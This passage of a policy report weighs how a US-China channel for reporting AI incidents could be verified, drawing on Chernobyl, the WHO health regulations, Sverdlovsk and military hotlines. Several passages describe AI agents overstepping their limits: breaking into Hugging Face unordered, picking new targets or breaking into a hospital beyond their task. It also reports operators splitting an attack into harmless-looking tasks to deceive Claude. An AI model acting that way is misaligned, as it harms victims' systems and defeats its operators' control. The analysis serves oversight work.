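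A state can know about a company's conduct without directing it. In a 2026 dispute over distillation, the practice of training a model on another model's outputs, American agencies accused Chinese AI companies of acting "likely with Chinese government awareness", according to AP's *China hits back at US claims of ‘malicious’ AI distillation*. China's Commerce Ministry called the claims groundless. Even if the accusation is true, awareness alone wouldn't make the companies' conduct China's own, though a state that knowingly tolerates harm may breach a separate duty. The Next Web's *China accuses the US of ‘AI hegemonism’ and threatens countermeasures* reports that Anthropic had earlier told US lawmakers that three Chinese companies were behind more than 16 million interactions with Claude. Account records might support that claim about the companies, but the claim about the government would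 need different evidence.

Agents make the rules harder to apply because they choose many of their own steps. If a Chinese intelligence officer told an agent to map a hospital's network and it deleted files instead, China would probably still be responsible, since the agent was a tool of a state organ. If a ministry instead hired the billing company to collect hospital prices and the company's agent broke in without being told to, the state's responsibility would depend, under the Commission's commentary, on whether the break-in was really incidental to the task or clearly went beyond it. Lawyers could argue for either answer. No international court appears to have decided a case about an AI agent.

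### Accident or deliberate attack?

A state isn't legally responsible for every attack. Intent still affects how a government reacts, but the victim's records are poor evidence of intent. An agent sends the same login request whether its operator ordered a break-in or only asked for a price list. A third party may also have redirected the agent with a prompt injection, which anyone can attempt if they can get the agent to read their text. Chocron and colleagues note that in each case the victim can see the harm but not which deployment caused it.

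Leaving a hidden way back in suggests that a break-in was deliberate, because the intruder may be planning to return. Suppose 10 out of 100 break-ins are deliberate, and intruders leave a hidden way back in during 60% of deliberate break-ins and 10% of accidental ones. That makes six deliberate cases and nine accidental ones. Finding a hidden way back in would therefore raise the probability that a break-in was deliberate from 10% to 40%, which is worrying but far from proof.

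Signs that used to indicate a human plan are also becoming less reliable. The agents that breached Hugging Face worked together like an organised team, although nobody at OpenAI had ordered the attack. METR needed OpenAI's internal records to work out what the agents were trying to do.

The operator's instructions are better evidence, but they can also mislead. The operators of GTG-1002 told Claude that they worked for legitimate security companies and were testing defences. They also divided the attack into small tasks that each looked harmless. An investigator who read only some of those instructions could mistake the deliberate attack for a security company's badly run test.

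The timing of human decisions might be harder to disguise. According to Anthropic, people approved the move from scanning a target to attacking it, the use of stolen passwords and the final choice of data to take. Records of a person reviewing stolen files and approving the next step would be strong evidence of a deliberate attack, but finding no approvals wouldn't prove an accident. In the DeepSeek case, the operator sent one message and left, and the agent then picked a new target by itself.

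## How have earlier notification agreements been verified?

For more than fifty years, governments have agreed to warn each other about nuclear accidents, disease outbreaks and unexplained missile launches. Most of these agreements give the recipient no right to inspect anything. Other countries have usually had to rely on what they could detect for themselves to check a warning or notice that one was missing.

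### Chernobyl

A reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded on 26 April 1986. No general treaty required the Soviet Union to tell its neighbours, and it didn't announce the accident for nearly three days.

Sweden first learned of the Chernobyl accident from its own instruments. On the morning of 28 April 1986, a radiation monitor at the Forsmark nuclear power station detected contamination on the shoes of arriving workers. According to the Swedish geological survey's report *Airborne gamma radiation measurements after the Chernobyl accident*, people initially suspected a leak at Forsmark, and the plant evacuated all nonessential staff. But other parts of Sweden soon reported raised radiation levels too, as did Finland.

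Jensen and Lindhe's *Monitoring the fallout* describes how Swedish scientists looked for the source. The defence research institute measured the mix of radioactive elements and concluded that the material came from a reactor, not a bomb. Caesium-134, for example, builds up in a working reactor, but a bomb produces hardly any. The meteorological institute calculated daily where the air over Sweden had come from, and that morning the path led back towards Lithuania, Belarus and Ukraine. Suspicion fell first on Ignalina, a large plant in Lithuania that was much closer than Chernobyl.

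Within hours, Sweden knew what kind of accident had happened and roughly where, though not at which plant. It informed its scientific attaché in Moscow and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear body, according to Nuclear Engineering International. The Soviet Union confirmed the accident that evening.

Other countries had detected the fallout but didn't raise the alarm. Bowdoin College's *Chernobyl in the News April-May 1986* cites New York Times reports that Polish scientists knew of abnormal radiation on 27 April and kept quiet because they feared mass hysteria. Poland was also a Soviet ally. A host state that found a foreign agent on its servers might be just as reluctant to report it, particularly if the agent's owner came from a major trading partner.

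### What the 1986 convention requires

The IAEA's members drafted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident in the summer of 1986, and it took effect on 27 October, six months after the Chernobyl explosion. Fischer's *History of the IAEA* says the treaty was prepared and approved in record time.

The *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (Centre for International Law, 1986) covers accidents that release radioactive material, or are likely to, and that could affect safety in another state. Under Article 2, the responsible state must "forthwith" notify the states that the accident may affect, directly or through the IAEA. It must state what happened, when and, where appropriate, exactly where. It must then promptly send further details, including the assumed or established cause and its own radiation measurements. The treaty sets no deadline in hours,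 and the state has to provide only the data "then available" to it.

The duty to notify covers facilities that belong to a member state or to companies under its "jurisdiction or control", including any reactor "wherever located". A Russian state company controls the Akkuyu nuclear plant in Turkey, so both Russia and Turkey would arguably have to give warning of an accident there. A similar rule for AI agents could make both the operator's state and the host state responsible for reporting incidents.

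The 1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident provides only weak means of checking a report. An affected state can ask for more information, and the reporting state must answer promptly "as far as is reasonably practicable". The convention gives no one the right to visit the site. Only Article 8 deals with independent detection. It lets a member that has no nuclear activities of its own, and that borders a non-member with an active nuclear programme, ask the IAEA to look into setting up a radiation monitoring system. Members can take disputes to arbitration or the International Court of Justice, but they can opt out of both when they join.

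The Soviet government made a political choice to give access to information about Chernobyl. In early May it invited the IAEA's director general, Hans Blix, who inspected the site from the air. Soviet experts spoke frankly about most of the defects in the reactor and its operation at a meeting in Vienna in August, according to Fischer. By then the Soviet Union could no longer hope to hide the accident, and it wanted to keep its other reactors running.

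In late September and October 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected ruthenium-106, a radioactive metal. Scientists traced it to the southern Urals, probably to Mayak, a Russian plant that reprocesses nuclear fuel. Russia denied that any accident had occurred there. The amounts that reached Europe were too small to endanger health, so the 1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident may not have required a warning. Foreign scientists could show that somebody had released the material, but they had no right to enter the plant to check whether it came from there.

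Smaller incidents are even harder to check. The IAEA tried for years to collect reports of incidents at nuclear power plants, but it met resistance because companies considered the information confidential. A joint system with the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency eventually received about 150 to 160 reports a year. Fischer gives totals of 87 for 1984 and 231 for 1985. Members chose which events to report, so an outsider couldn't tell from those totals whether reactors had become less safe or operators had become more honest.

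### Outbreaks and the 24-hour reply

The International Health Regulations, which bind 196 countries, have a better procedure for when governments fail to report. They assign the World Health Organization (WHO), the UN's health agency, to look for unreported outbreaks.

The current articles appear in WHO's *Notification to States Parties of amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024). Under Article 6, a state must notify WHO within 24 hours of assessing an event on its territory that may become an international health emergency. Hamblion (2023), in *IHR Operational Processes*, summarises the test for whether a report is due. A few diseases, such as smallpox and SARS, always qualify. Otherwise, officials ask four questions:

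- Is the effect on public health serious?
- Is the event unusual or unexpected?
- Could it spread internationally?
- Could it lead to restrictions on travel or trade?

Two "yes" answers are enough. The AI channel has no comparable test, at least in public.

If a state sends no notification, WHO can act on other reports, such as news articles or messages from doctors, but Article 9 of the International Health Regulations requires it to consult the state first. Under Article 10, the state has 24 hours to acknowledge WHO's request for verification and supply whatever information is available. Hamblion writes that in an average month WHO scans about 60,000 pieces of information, picks out 1,000 relevant signals and identifies 35 new events.

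The International Health Regulations use "verification" to mean a state's own confirmation of what is happening on its territory. This is much weaker than checking the state's account against evidence it doesn't control. WHO can offer to help with an on-site assessment, but the state can refuse. If it does and the danger is great enough, WHO "may" share what it knows with other countries under the earlier text, and "should" under the 2024 amendments. The amendments took effect for most countries in September 2025, but the United States rejected them.

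Another provision covers evidence found outside the country where an outbreak began. A state that finds an infected traveller or contaminated goods from abroad must, as far as practicable, tell WHO within 24 hours. An equivalent rule for AI would require Malaysia to report an agent it found attacking an American hospital from servers in Johor, even if a Chinese company was running the agent. But Malaysia would need to find the agent first, and it has no designated body to report to.

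States often answer verification requests late. Hamblion reports that 66% of replies in 2022 arrived "in 24-48hrs", so at least a third missed the 24-hour deadline. The phrase could mean within 48 hours, in which case about a third took longer than two days, or between 24 and 48 hours, in which case two thirds were up to a day late.

### Wuhan

The best-known test of these rules began on 30 December 2019, when the health commission in Wuhan, China, sent hospitals two urgent notices about an unexplained pneumonia. The notices leaked online within minutes. A Chinese news organisation reported on them, and a translation of its report reached ProMED, an American platform that collects early signs of outbreaks. The Congressional Research Service's *COVID-19 and China* cites Michael Ryan, WHO's emergencies director, as saying that WHO headquarters first learned of the outbreak from this post. According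 to WHO, its office in China also noticed a public statement by the Wuhan commission on 31 December. Neither the ProMED post nor the commission's statement was the notification that Article 6 requires.

The South China Morning Post reports that on 1 and 2 January WHO asked the Chinese authorities for information, which it received on 3 January. Ryan said that countries had 24 to 48 hours to respond and that China had responded immediately. The Congressional Research Service points out that the regulations allow only 24 hours. The authorities may have acknowledged the first request in time and sent the details later, which would explain part of the disagreement.

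China took longer to share information about the virus itself, and those delays mattered more. Chinese state media say the Wuhan Institute of Virology had sequenced the virus's genome by 2 January. China gave WHO a sequence on 11 January, after a team led by a professor in Shanghai had posted one online. The Chinese government didn't confirm that the disease was spreading between people until 20 January, three weeks after the leak.

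WHO publicly praised China's openness throughout January 2020. An Associated Press investigation, published in Fortune as *China significantly delayed releasing coronavirus info* (2020), found that WHO officials were privately frustrated at how little information China was giving them. WHO had no right to enter Wuhan and depended on Chinese officials for information, so it had a reason to stay polite. A neutral body asked to check AI incidents would be in the same position if it could get evidence only from the state it was checking.

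China still reported much faster than in 2002 and 2003, when it waited more than two months to tell WHO about SARS. The newer rules may have helped, but so did the people who leaked the notices. They enabled WHO to ask about an outbreak it might otherwise have learned of much later, but they couldn't tell WHO how the virus spread. WHO had to wait for China to provide that information.

### The Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak

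For more than a decade, the Soviet Union gave a false explanation for a 1979 anthrax outbreak. In early April that year, a military laboratory in the Urals city of Sverdlovsk (now Yekaterinburg) accidentally released anthrax spores, killing at least 66 people.

The Soviet Union belonged to the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons but has no inspectors and doesn't require members to report accidents. Members can consult each other or complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. When the United States asked about the outbreak in 1980, Soviet officials said people had fallen ill from eating meat from infected animals.

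This lie was believable because it fitted most of what outsiders knew. Anthrax occurs naturally in livestock, and people catch it from meat. American intelligence agencies suspected the laboratory but couldn't prove its role from satellite pictures and emigrants' accounts. In 1988 Soviet doctors presented the meat story in the United States, and some American scientists found it plausible.

The evidence that could have disproved the Soviet claim that contaminated food caused the outbreak was in Sverdlovsk. Inhaled anthrax damages the body differently from anthrax in food, so the victims' tissues would show how they had been infected. The KGB, the Soviet security service, confiscated hospital records, but two local pathologists hid tissue samples and notes. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the military had caused the outbreak. American and Russian scientists then visited the city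 and mapped where the victims had been on 2 April 1979. Most had been in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory, and animals had died further along the same line.

Correcting the Soviet account therefore took 13 years, a change of government and a visit to the site. In 1986 the convention's members agreed to report unusual outbreaks to each other every year, but they gave nobody the power to check these declarations, and many members haven't submitted them.

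### Accidents with nuclear weapons

In September 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union signed an agreement to reduce the risk of accidental nuclear war. Each promised to notify the other immediately of an accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might involve the detonation of one of its nuclear weapons and could create a risk of war. They also agreed to announce some missile launches in advance.

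Another article requires a country to tell the other side at once if its warning systems detect unidentified objects or signs of interference that could create a risk of nuclear war. A similar rule for AI agents would require the victim of an intrusion to ask the other government about it before assuming that government had ordered it. The article doesn't require the victim to know who is responsible, which is useful when tracing an agent could take weeks.

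The agreement does not provide for inspections, but each side could check launch notices with its own satellites, which detect the heat of a missile's engine, and radars, which follow its path. A 1988 agreement extended the notice requirement to all launches of intercontinental and submarine-launched ballistic missiles, with at least 24 hours' warning. Either country would probably have detected an unannounced launch of such a missile by the other within minutes. It is much less clear how often, if ever, either has used the clause on accidents, and an accident inside a weapons depot might not have been visible from outside.

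Even an accurate notice can fail to reach the people who need it. In January 1995 Norway launched a rocket to study the northern lights. It had notified Russia weeks earlier, but the notice didn't reach the Russian radar operators, who thought the rocket might be an American missile. President Yeltsin activated his nuclear briefcase, which he could use to order a strike, before the operators saw that the rocket was heading away from Russia.

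### American calls that China didn't answer

The United States and China have had a direct line between their leaders since 1998, but it has a poor record in crises. According to Karson and Koh's *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, China didn't answer American calls on it after the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 or an air collision near the island of Hainan in 2001.

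During NATO's war against Yugoslavia, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese journalists. The United States quickly admitted the bombing and said that its planners had confused the embassy with a military supply office, partly because of outdated maps. A senior American diplomat went to Beijing in June 1999 to explain the mistakes in detail, but the Chinese government rejected the explanation as unconvincing. Both governments agreed on who had dropped the bombs but disagreed about intent, and the United States held the planners' records. China would have the same difficulty verifying an American report that an AI agent had broken into a Chinese network by accident.

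A Chinese fighter and an American surveillance plane collided off the island of Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, and the damaged American plane landed on the island. Each government blamed the other's pilot. China had the plane and held its 24 crew members for 11 days, so the United States could not at first inspect the damage or question the crew.

A separate line between the two defence ministries, the Defense Telephone Link, opened in 2008. According to Karson and Koh, a call requires 48 hours' notice. OpenAI's agents were in Hugging Face's main systems for about two days, so a call requested at the start of such an intrusion might not have taken place until the intrusion was ending.

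Karson and Koh report that China also left the Defense Telephone Link unused twice when relations were bad, in 2022, when US House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan, and in 2023, when a Chinese balloon crossed the United States. China said the balloon was a civilian weather craft that had blown off course. The United States shot it down and could examine the equipment instead of relying on China's description, although the wreckage couldn't fully settle whether China had intended that route.

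Regular meetings have lasted better than emergency calls. The US and Chinese militaries have discussed safety at sea under a 1998 agreement, which Godek and Elmgren's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* uses as a model for AI. But China cancelled those meetings too after Nancy Pelosi's 2022 visit to Taiwan, and they resumed only in 2024.

### Could anyone else detect the event?

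| Event | Who else could detect it | What outsiders couldn't establish alone | When the responsible state gave its account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chernobyl, 1986 | Neighbouring countries, with radiation monitors | Why the reactor had exploded | Admission after nearly 3 days; detailed explanation after 4 months |
| Wuhan outbreak, 2019 | Anyone who saw the leaked notices | Which virus it was and how it spread | Reply to WHO 3 days after the post on ProMED; spread between people confirmed after 20 days |
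| Sverdlovsk outbreak, 1979 | Foreign intelligence agencies, in part | Whether victims had inhaled or eaten the anthrax | False account by 1980; admission after 13 years |
| Long-range missile launch | The other side, with satellites and radars | The purpose of the launch | At least a day beforehand, under the 1988 agreement |
| Belgrade bombing, 1999 | China, as the victim | Whether it was deliberate | Quick admission, but China rejected the explanation |

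States gave an account sooner when others could see the event, as expected if they weigh the consequences of silence against those of admission. The cases can't prove that detection was the reason, because Soviet politics also changed between 1979 and 1986. An earlier Soviet leader might have handled an accident like Chernobyl differently.

An earlier Soviet accident supports the explanation, though. In 1957 a tank of nuclear waste exploded at Mayak, the plant scientists later linked to the ruthenium. Most of the fallout landed inside the Soviet Union, which didn't publicly acknowledge the accident until 1989. The CIA learned of it within a few years but kept the information secret, so its discovery didn't force the Soviet Union to admit the accident.

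In most of these cases, outsiders could establish what had happened long before they could establish why. Sweden could tell that a reactor had released the fallout, but not what had gone wrong inside it. China knew exactly where the bombs had landed in Belgrade without knowing what the American planners had been thinking.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

Wind carried fallout from Chernobyl across borders, so Sweden could detect it whether or not Moscow cooperated. Sweden had built a network of radiation stations in the late 1950s to monitor fallout from weapons tests, and they worked just as well for a reactor accident. An AI agent, by contrast, leaves traces only on the computers and networks it uses, and only if someone has set them to keep a log. No country has instruments that can detect a foreign agent's activity in a third country's data centre from outside.

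Physical evidence is also hard to destroy. Caesium-137 has a half-life of about 30 years, and Soviet officials couldn't have removed it from Swedish soil. Scientists could still examine tissue from Sverdlovsk after 13 years. But the operator of the agent in Johor could delete its log in seconds, and the provider might routinely erase its connection records a few months later, so an AI incident that a government denied for 13 years would probably leave nothing to examine.

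In the earlier cases, the location of the evidence was a better guide to its source than it is for AI agents. When fallout from Chernobyl reached Sweden in 1986, scientists there could compare the wind's path with a short list of known, fixed reactors. An AI agent's network address shows only where its operator rented a server, which may be in a third country.

Governments also have different motives when the incident is a computer intrusion. They rarely want a reactor to explode or a disease to spread, so they usually share at least some interest in finding out what happened, but they do want access to each other's computers. A report of an accidental intrusion could therefore hide a programme that the reporting state means to continue, as the Soviet account of Sverdlovsk did.

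Unlike investigators of a foreign laboratory accident, the victim of an AI agent has part of the evidence on its own machines from the start, just as the balloon's wreckage was in American waters. The victim can give both governments exact copies of its log, though the log would be poor evidence of intent, as in the port case.

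## Which verification arrangements could support the incident channel?

### Should the channel verify anything?

Some specialists think the channel should only carry messages and that others should check them. Karson and Koh, of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, want a voluntary channel that is used to share technical facts and is "not a venue for attribution". Agencies with technical staff would run it and exchange routine messages to keep the line in use between emergencies.

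The case for an incident channel without enforceable commitments is mostly political. China may ask for concessions in return for taking part, as it has with earlier mechanisms, and a channel without such commitments gives it less to bargain over. Proponents also want to keep clearly hostile state operations out of the channel, because accusations could end the conversation.

Past agreements give some support to this caution. In *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*, Kimmel, a former American diplomat, recalls that in 2015 the two governments promised not to support hacking that steals trade secrets for commercial advantage. The promise didn't last, partly because it depended on intent and neither side trusted the other to judge that. Kimmel also asked seven former US officials, all of whom had taken part in official talks with China, to rate twelve possible topics for an AI dialogue. They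 gave only two of them, nuclear risk and using AI to repair open-source software, a better than even chance of progress, though seven people is a tiny sample.

The obvious objection is that an unchecked message is cheap to fake, since a guilty government would also call its intrusion an accident.

A message that can't be verified can still calm people, though. *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline* (Ruhl, 2024) describes a reported case from 2020, when American officials learned that China feared a surprise attack. General Mark Milley allegedly told his Chinese counterpart that he would call ahead if the United States was going to attack. China couldn't verify the promise, and it isn't known how much the call helped. Ruhl points out that most crisis communications are secret and nobody can test what would have happened without the hotline.

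Routine messages also build a record that the recipient can partly check. Suppose a government falsifies one report in five, and the other side can independently check 30% of the reports it receives. Each report has a 6% chance of exposing a lie, and the chance of exposing at least one lie over 20 reports is about 71%. However, a government could report small incidents honestly for years and lie only about a serious one.

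The rule against attribution has a practical problem too. In the hospital case, American officials wouldn't know at first whether they were dealing with a careless billing company or an intelligence service. If they had to find out before using the channel, they couldn't use it when they were most worried. It would be better to let either government ask about any incident, and to move the conversation elsewhere if evidence of a state operation appears.

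### Reviews after an incident and reforms at home

In a later, more ambitious proposal from the institute, Godek and Elmgren call for a standing dialogue to agree on definitions, exchange information routinely, set notification procedures and review incidents afterwards. Subgroups would include technical officials, company representatives and cybersecurity specialists, both military and civilian. A review would let the recipient ask why a report changed or what the sender left out, although the sender could still refuse to answer.

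The Hugging Face breach would make a good trial because much of the evidence is already public. Before the September summit, the Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) suggested that American officials give their Chinese counterparts a technical briefing on it and take questions. Chinese specialists could compare the answers with accounts from two companies and METR.

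Lee and Hedlin would start with domestic measures, because neither government currently gets the information it would need to pass on. They want the United States to have binding rules for testing advanced models, and independent auditors chosen and paid by an industry body or a government agency. They suggest that China's internet regulator could define how companies report while technical bodies develop the tests. They expect binding, verifiable agreements between the two countries to take a long time.

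Karson and Koh agree that domestic reporting is weak but don't want to wait for it to mature. Governments can probably set up the channel while they improve domestic reporting, because naming contacts and agreeing on a form require no legislation. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, also recommends starting with emergency contact points between the relevant agencies. Xiao, of Tsinghua University in Beijing, adds that both governments should avoid new technology restrictions just before a dialogue. Washington released its rule on rented chips three days before the leaders met in Shenzhen.

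Better reporting by AI developers wouldn't solve the hospital case, however, because the Chinese developer has no log of what the billing company's copy did. A domestic rule would have to cover companies that run agents, including on rented servers abroad.

### When would a report be due?

The published proposals would treat the hospital break-in differently. Karson and Koh define an incident as an event that endangers life or property and needs an "urgent large-scale response". Copying a few thousand billing records probably wouldn't qualify, though American officials might not know for days that the agent had only copied records.

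*Proposing A Bilateral U.S.-China Frontier AI Incident Reporting System* sets much lower thresholds: death or serious harm to more than one person, losses above $200,000, or a serious breach or disruption of critical infrastructure for over an hour. The agent was in the hospital's database for only 28 minutes, which is under the one-hour threshold, but the hospital's losses would exceed $200,000 if it spent a little over $50 on each of 4,000 affected patients. The proposal gives governments 48 hours from the incident to report it. A government can't meet that deadline if nobody notices the incident in time, so the 48 hours should start when the government learns of the incident.

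Gomez and Machado propose a longer test, with eight criteria, in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?* Some events, such as the theft of a model's weights or a developer's loss of control, would trigger an alert before anyone had confirmed harm. For others, officials would consider how severe the harm is and whether containing it requires help from another country. The hospital break-in would probably meet the containment condition, since somebody has to stop a server in Malaysia. Gomez and Machado warn that a rule fails if the person who must apply it lacks the necessary data, and that legal definitions can be hard to apply under time pressure.

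A simple rule would require a report whenever an agent gains unauthorised access to a system in the other country. It would produce more reports than the other rules, many of them about minor incidents, but an official could apply it without first estimating the damage.

### Five arrangements

Researchers have clearly proposed only one of these arrangements for the channel, the one that uses messages alone. The other four are hypothetical designs, included for comparison and assembled from proposals and treaties made for other purposes.

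| Arrangement | Where the idea comes from | Who would have to agree | What secrets others might see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages only | Published proposals, including Karson and Koh's | The United States and China | Very few, because the sender chooses what to write |
| Log preservation and answers to queries | Hypothetical; combines tamper-evident logs with searches on request | Both governments, their companies, and the providers those companies use | The customer's name and the other sites its server contacted |
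| Notification by the host state | Hypothetical; adapts the disease rule on cases from abroad | Malaysia, and Singapore for the customer file | Which foreign companies rent servers there |
| Neutral technical panel | Hypothetical; extends proposals for joint reviews | Both governments, Malaysia, Singapore, the provider and the operator | The instruction, the agent's steps and its hacking methods |
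| Standing monitoring at data centres | Hypothetical here; Harack and colleagues designed it to check treaty limits on AI | All of the above, plus the buildings' owners and many other customers | How innocent customers use their servers |

Suppose the hospital notices the break-in the next morning and gives American officials its log, which contains the time of the break-in, the server's address in Johor and the list of copied files. The officials contact the other governments that day. The billing company did only what the earlier account describes. To assess whether Beijing could cheat, we have to ask what it could have concealed if an intelligence officer had actually given the order.

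### Messages only

On the first day, Washington would tell Beijing about the break-in and ask what it knew. Beijing would learn that an American hospital had a problem with a server in Johor, but not the customer's name, which is held in Singapore. Beijing could therefore truthfully reply that it had no information, and Washington would learn nothing from the reply.

A month later, Beijing might still have nothing to add unless the billing company had come forward. If it had, Beijing could report that the agent had entered one hospital by accident and that the company had shut it down. Washington could compare the login and the copied files with the hospital's log.

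Under this arrangement, a cheating Chinese government could hide the officer's order, any other break-ins and a copy of the agent still running elsewhere. American police could separately ask Malaysia and Singapore for evidence, as they could under any of the five arrangements, but this one would not help them.

### Keeping logs and answering questions

Under this arrangement, each government would promise to do two things when the other reported an intrusion. Within 24 hours, it would order the companies under its authority to keep the relevant records and deposit their hashes. Within ten days, it would answer a fixed list of factual questions, such as when the agent started and stopped and which other networks it contacted.

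*The First 72 Hours After a Frontier-AI Incident* recommends a similar order of work inside a company. An incident team would spend the first six hours securing logs and recording model versions, before anyone settled on an explanation. Working in this order, the governments could disagree for weeks about what had happened without losing the evidence.

The promise is hard to keep in a third country because neither government has clear authority over the Singapore provider. To address this, China could require its companies to rent abroad only from providers whose contracts allow them to keep connection records for six months and answer both governments' questions. The United States would impose the same condition on American companies. Providers would then have their customers' permission to answer, which removes one common reason for refusing.

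With such a contract, the provider could preserve its records on the first day. Washington would have a hash but no explanation. By the end of the month, it should have the customer's name, the rental hours, the server's other connections and Beijing's account of the employee's instruction. Beijing would learn which company to question, which it might not have discovered otherwise.

This evidence could change American officials' minds when a plain denial couldn't. Suppose, using invented figures, that 10 in 100 intrusions are deliberate, that an innocent government can produce convincing records in 80% of cases, and that a guilty one can fake them in 20%. Officials would see convincing records after 72 of the 90 accidents and two of the 10 deliberate attacks, so seeing them would lower the chance that an intrusion was deliberate from 10% to under 3%. If the records never came, the chance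 would rise to about 31%, but an accident would still be more likely.

The operator could rewrite its instruction before the preservation order arrived. An intelligence service could avoid the contract rule by renting through a foreign shell company. Some providers would refuse to sign, since an answer about a Chinese customer might expose them to American penalties for supplying restricted chips. Washington would have to give providers a promise they could enforce that it would not use their answers in export cases.

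### Notification by the host state

Malaysia could send the US and Chinese governments the same short notice whenever it had good reason to believe that an agent running on its territory had broken into a system in either country. It wouldn't need permission from either government to begin.

In the hospital case, Malaysia would probably learn of the break-in from American officials. On the first day, it could confirm that the address belonged to a server in Johor, say whether the server was still running, and tell the provider to preserve its records. Beijing would hear these facts from Malaysia as well as Washington. Within a month, Malaysia might also report the server's connections and, if Singapore helped, the customer's name.

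The instruction would remain in China, so Beijing could still conceal an officer's role. It could also ask Malaysia to delay the notice until connection records had expired, or direct its agents to data centres that Chinese companies run. Sending identical notices to both states at the same time would make favouritism harder, but Malaysia could still delay both notices.

Host notices would be more useful if Malaysia could find incidents that nobody else had reported. In the earlier invented example, a month without an American report still had a 23% chance of containing an incident. If host states independently noticed one in five of those incidents, a month with neither an American report nor a host notice would still have about a 19% chance. Malaysia would have to find a much larger share before the absence of a notice was strong evidence that no incident had occurred. Cloud providers could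 help by reporting servers that try passwords on hundreds of foreign sites, which would not require anyone to read customers' files.

### A neutral technical panel

Each government might choose one specialist for a panel, with three more from countries acceptable to both. The hospital, the provider and the billing company would bring their records to a secure room in a third country. The panel would answer a few agreed questions, such as whether the logs match and whether the server contacted other hospitals, and would publish only the answers.

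On the first day, it could do little more than open a case and receive hashes. A month might be enough for a limited finding if everyone had preserved their records. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI investigating one incident, but here the records are in four countries and the companies work in at least two languages.

The panel would also let Beijing check American claims. The hospital might have overestimated the damage or blamed the agent for damage done by an earlier intruder, and Chinese officials would have little reason to trust its account. If the evidence was incomplete, the panel could say which record was missing and who had not supplied it.

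*Proposing A Bilateral U.S.-China Frontier AI Incident Reporting System* recommends that developers from both countries review reports together. The developers would understand the systems, but they would also be examining their competitors' failures. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) warns that a test of an AI system's hacking ability could also help train that ability. The agent's record is sensitive for the same reason, so the developers should not be able to take it with them after the review.

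Specialists would need protection as well. Xiao wants researchers to be able to talk without risking their future travel or the companies they represent. A panel member who expected an unwelcome finding to cause trouble when traveling might call the evidence inconclusive instead.

A cheating Chinese government could withhold the officer's order or give the panel a false instruction. A false instruction would be harder to produce than a false message because it would have to fit the hospital's log, the provider's connections and any hashes that companies had already deposited. But an order given in person might leave no record.

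### Standing monitoring at data centres

If monitoring were already in place, Washington could send the address and time and get a match within hours. A device on the data centre's links could also show which other networks the server had contacted. Beijing could receive the same result, so both governments would know on the first day that the connection was real.

Over the following month, inspectors might confirm which model was running and, if the operator supplied the encryption keys, what the agent sent to the hospital. They would still have to ask the operator why the agent was there.

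This arrangement is the fastest for incidents at a monitored site, but it is also the easiest to avoid. An agent can run on an ordinary server, so an intelligence service could run it in a small data centre without the devices or in another country. To make evasion difficult, the governments would have to monitor thousands of customers who had done nothing wrong.

Keeping logs and adding host notices would therefore probably be the best next step beyond messages alone. Together they could preserve the Johor records before the provider deleted them, and give both governments a source that neither fully controls. A panel could then examine the few cases still in dispute. Monitoring would save time on the first day, but its political drawbacks seem much too great for incidents like this one.

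### What Malaysia has to gain and lose

Malaysia has attracted nearly $100 billion of data centre investment since 2021, according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). Malaysia doesn't want customers to think the government reads their files. The Straits Times reports that American investors contributed about RM60 billion in the first nine months of 2026, while China and Singapore contributed about RM38 billion each.

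One bad policy might do limited damage. The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls* cites a worst-case estimate by CIMB, a Malaysian bank, that the new chip rule could lower economic growth in 2027 by 0.19 percentage points. This case assumes that data centre operations stop for six months and a quarter of the capacity under construction is postponed. The reduction is small for an economy growing at around 5% a year, but the loss would fall mainly on one industry. An incident notice would presumably do far less harm, unless it led Washington to cut off a large data centre's chip supply.

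Neutrality is harder to preserve. Amir Hamzah Azizan, Malaysia's second finance minister, said of the chip controls that "we will comply" with whatever rules the relevant country sets. Beijing could reasonably wonder whether Malaysia would defer in the same way if Washington wanted a Chinese company blamed in an incident report.

Malaysia could reduce this suspicion by putting the reporting duty in its own law and applying it to every customer, including American ones. It would report facts about servers and leave others to assign blame. A separate office should handle the notices and have no power to pass them to export investigators. Washington might dislike that separation, and China might dislike any Malaysian notice about a Chinese company, but Malaysia could more easily defend following an existing rule than granting a favour during an incident.

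Malaysia also has reasons to want such a rule. If it stays silent, either power may assume it is protecting the other. A reliable process could let it close one server quickly instead of facing demands to restrict a whole group of customers.

It doesn't yet have the information it would need. Its trade ministry has no details from operators about their customers in China, according to The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026). An analyst at MBSB Research said that operators haven't previously had to disclose this and that most are bound by confidentiality agreements.

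Malaysia is preparing disclosure rules, but they will cover only AI chips subject to American export controls. The billing company could run its agent's program on an ordinary processor, and the rules would not cover it. The ministry can at least contact data centre operators. Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026) reports that the ministry plans to notify all 117 approved data centre projects of the American requirements once Washington communicates them officially.

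Malaysia's government expects to present a data centre bill to parliament in 2027. The bill could require providers to keep connection records for six months and name someone who can answer an urgent request at night. Nobody appears to have proposed these clauses. Providers would need some extra storage and staff time, but this would be much cheaper than building a national monitoring system. The government would also need a small technical team to read the records, because a provider could otherwise choose which entries to explain.

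### A notification that the other side can check

Karson and Koh suggest that the governments base a shared form on existing systems, such as the OECD's reporting framework and the AI Incident Database. Those systems mainly help people describe and classify incidents. A form for this channel should also list where the recipient can look for evidence.

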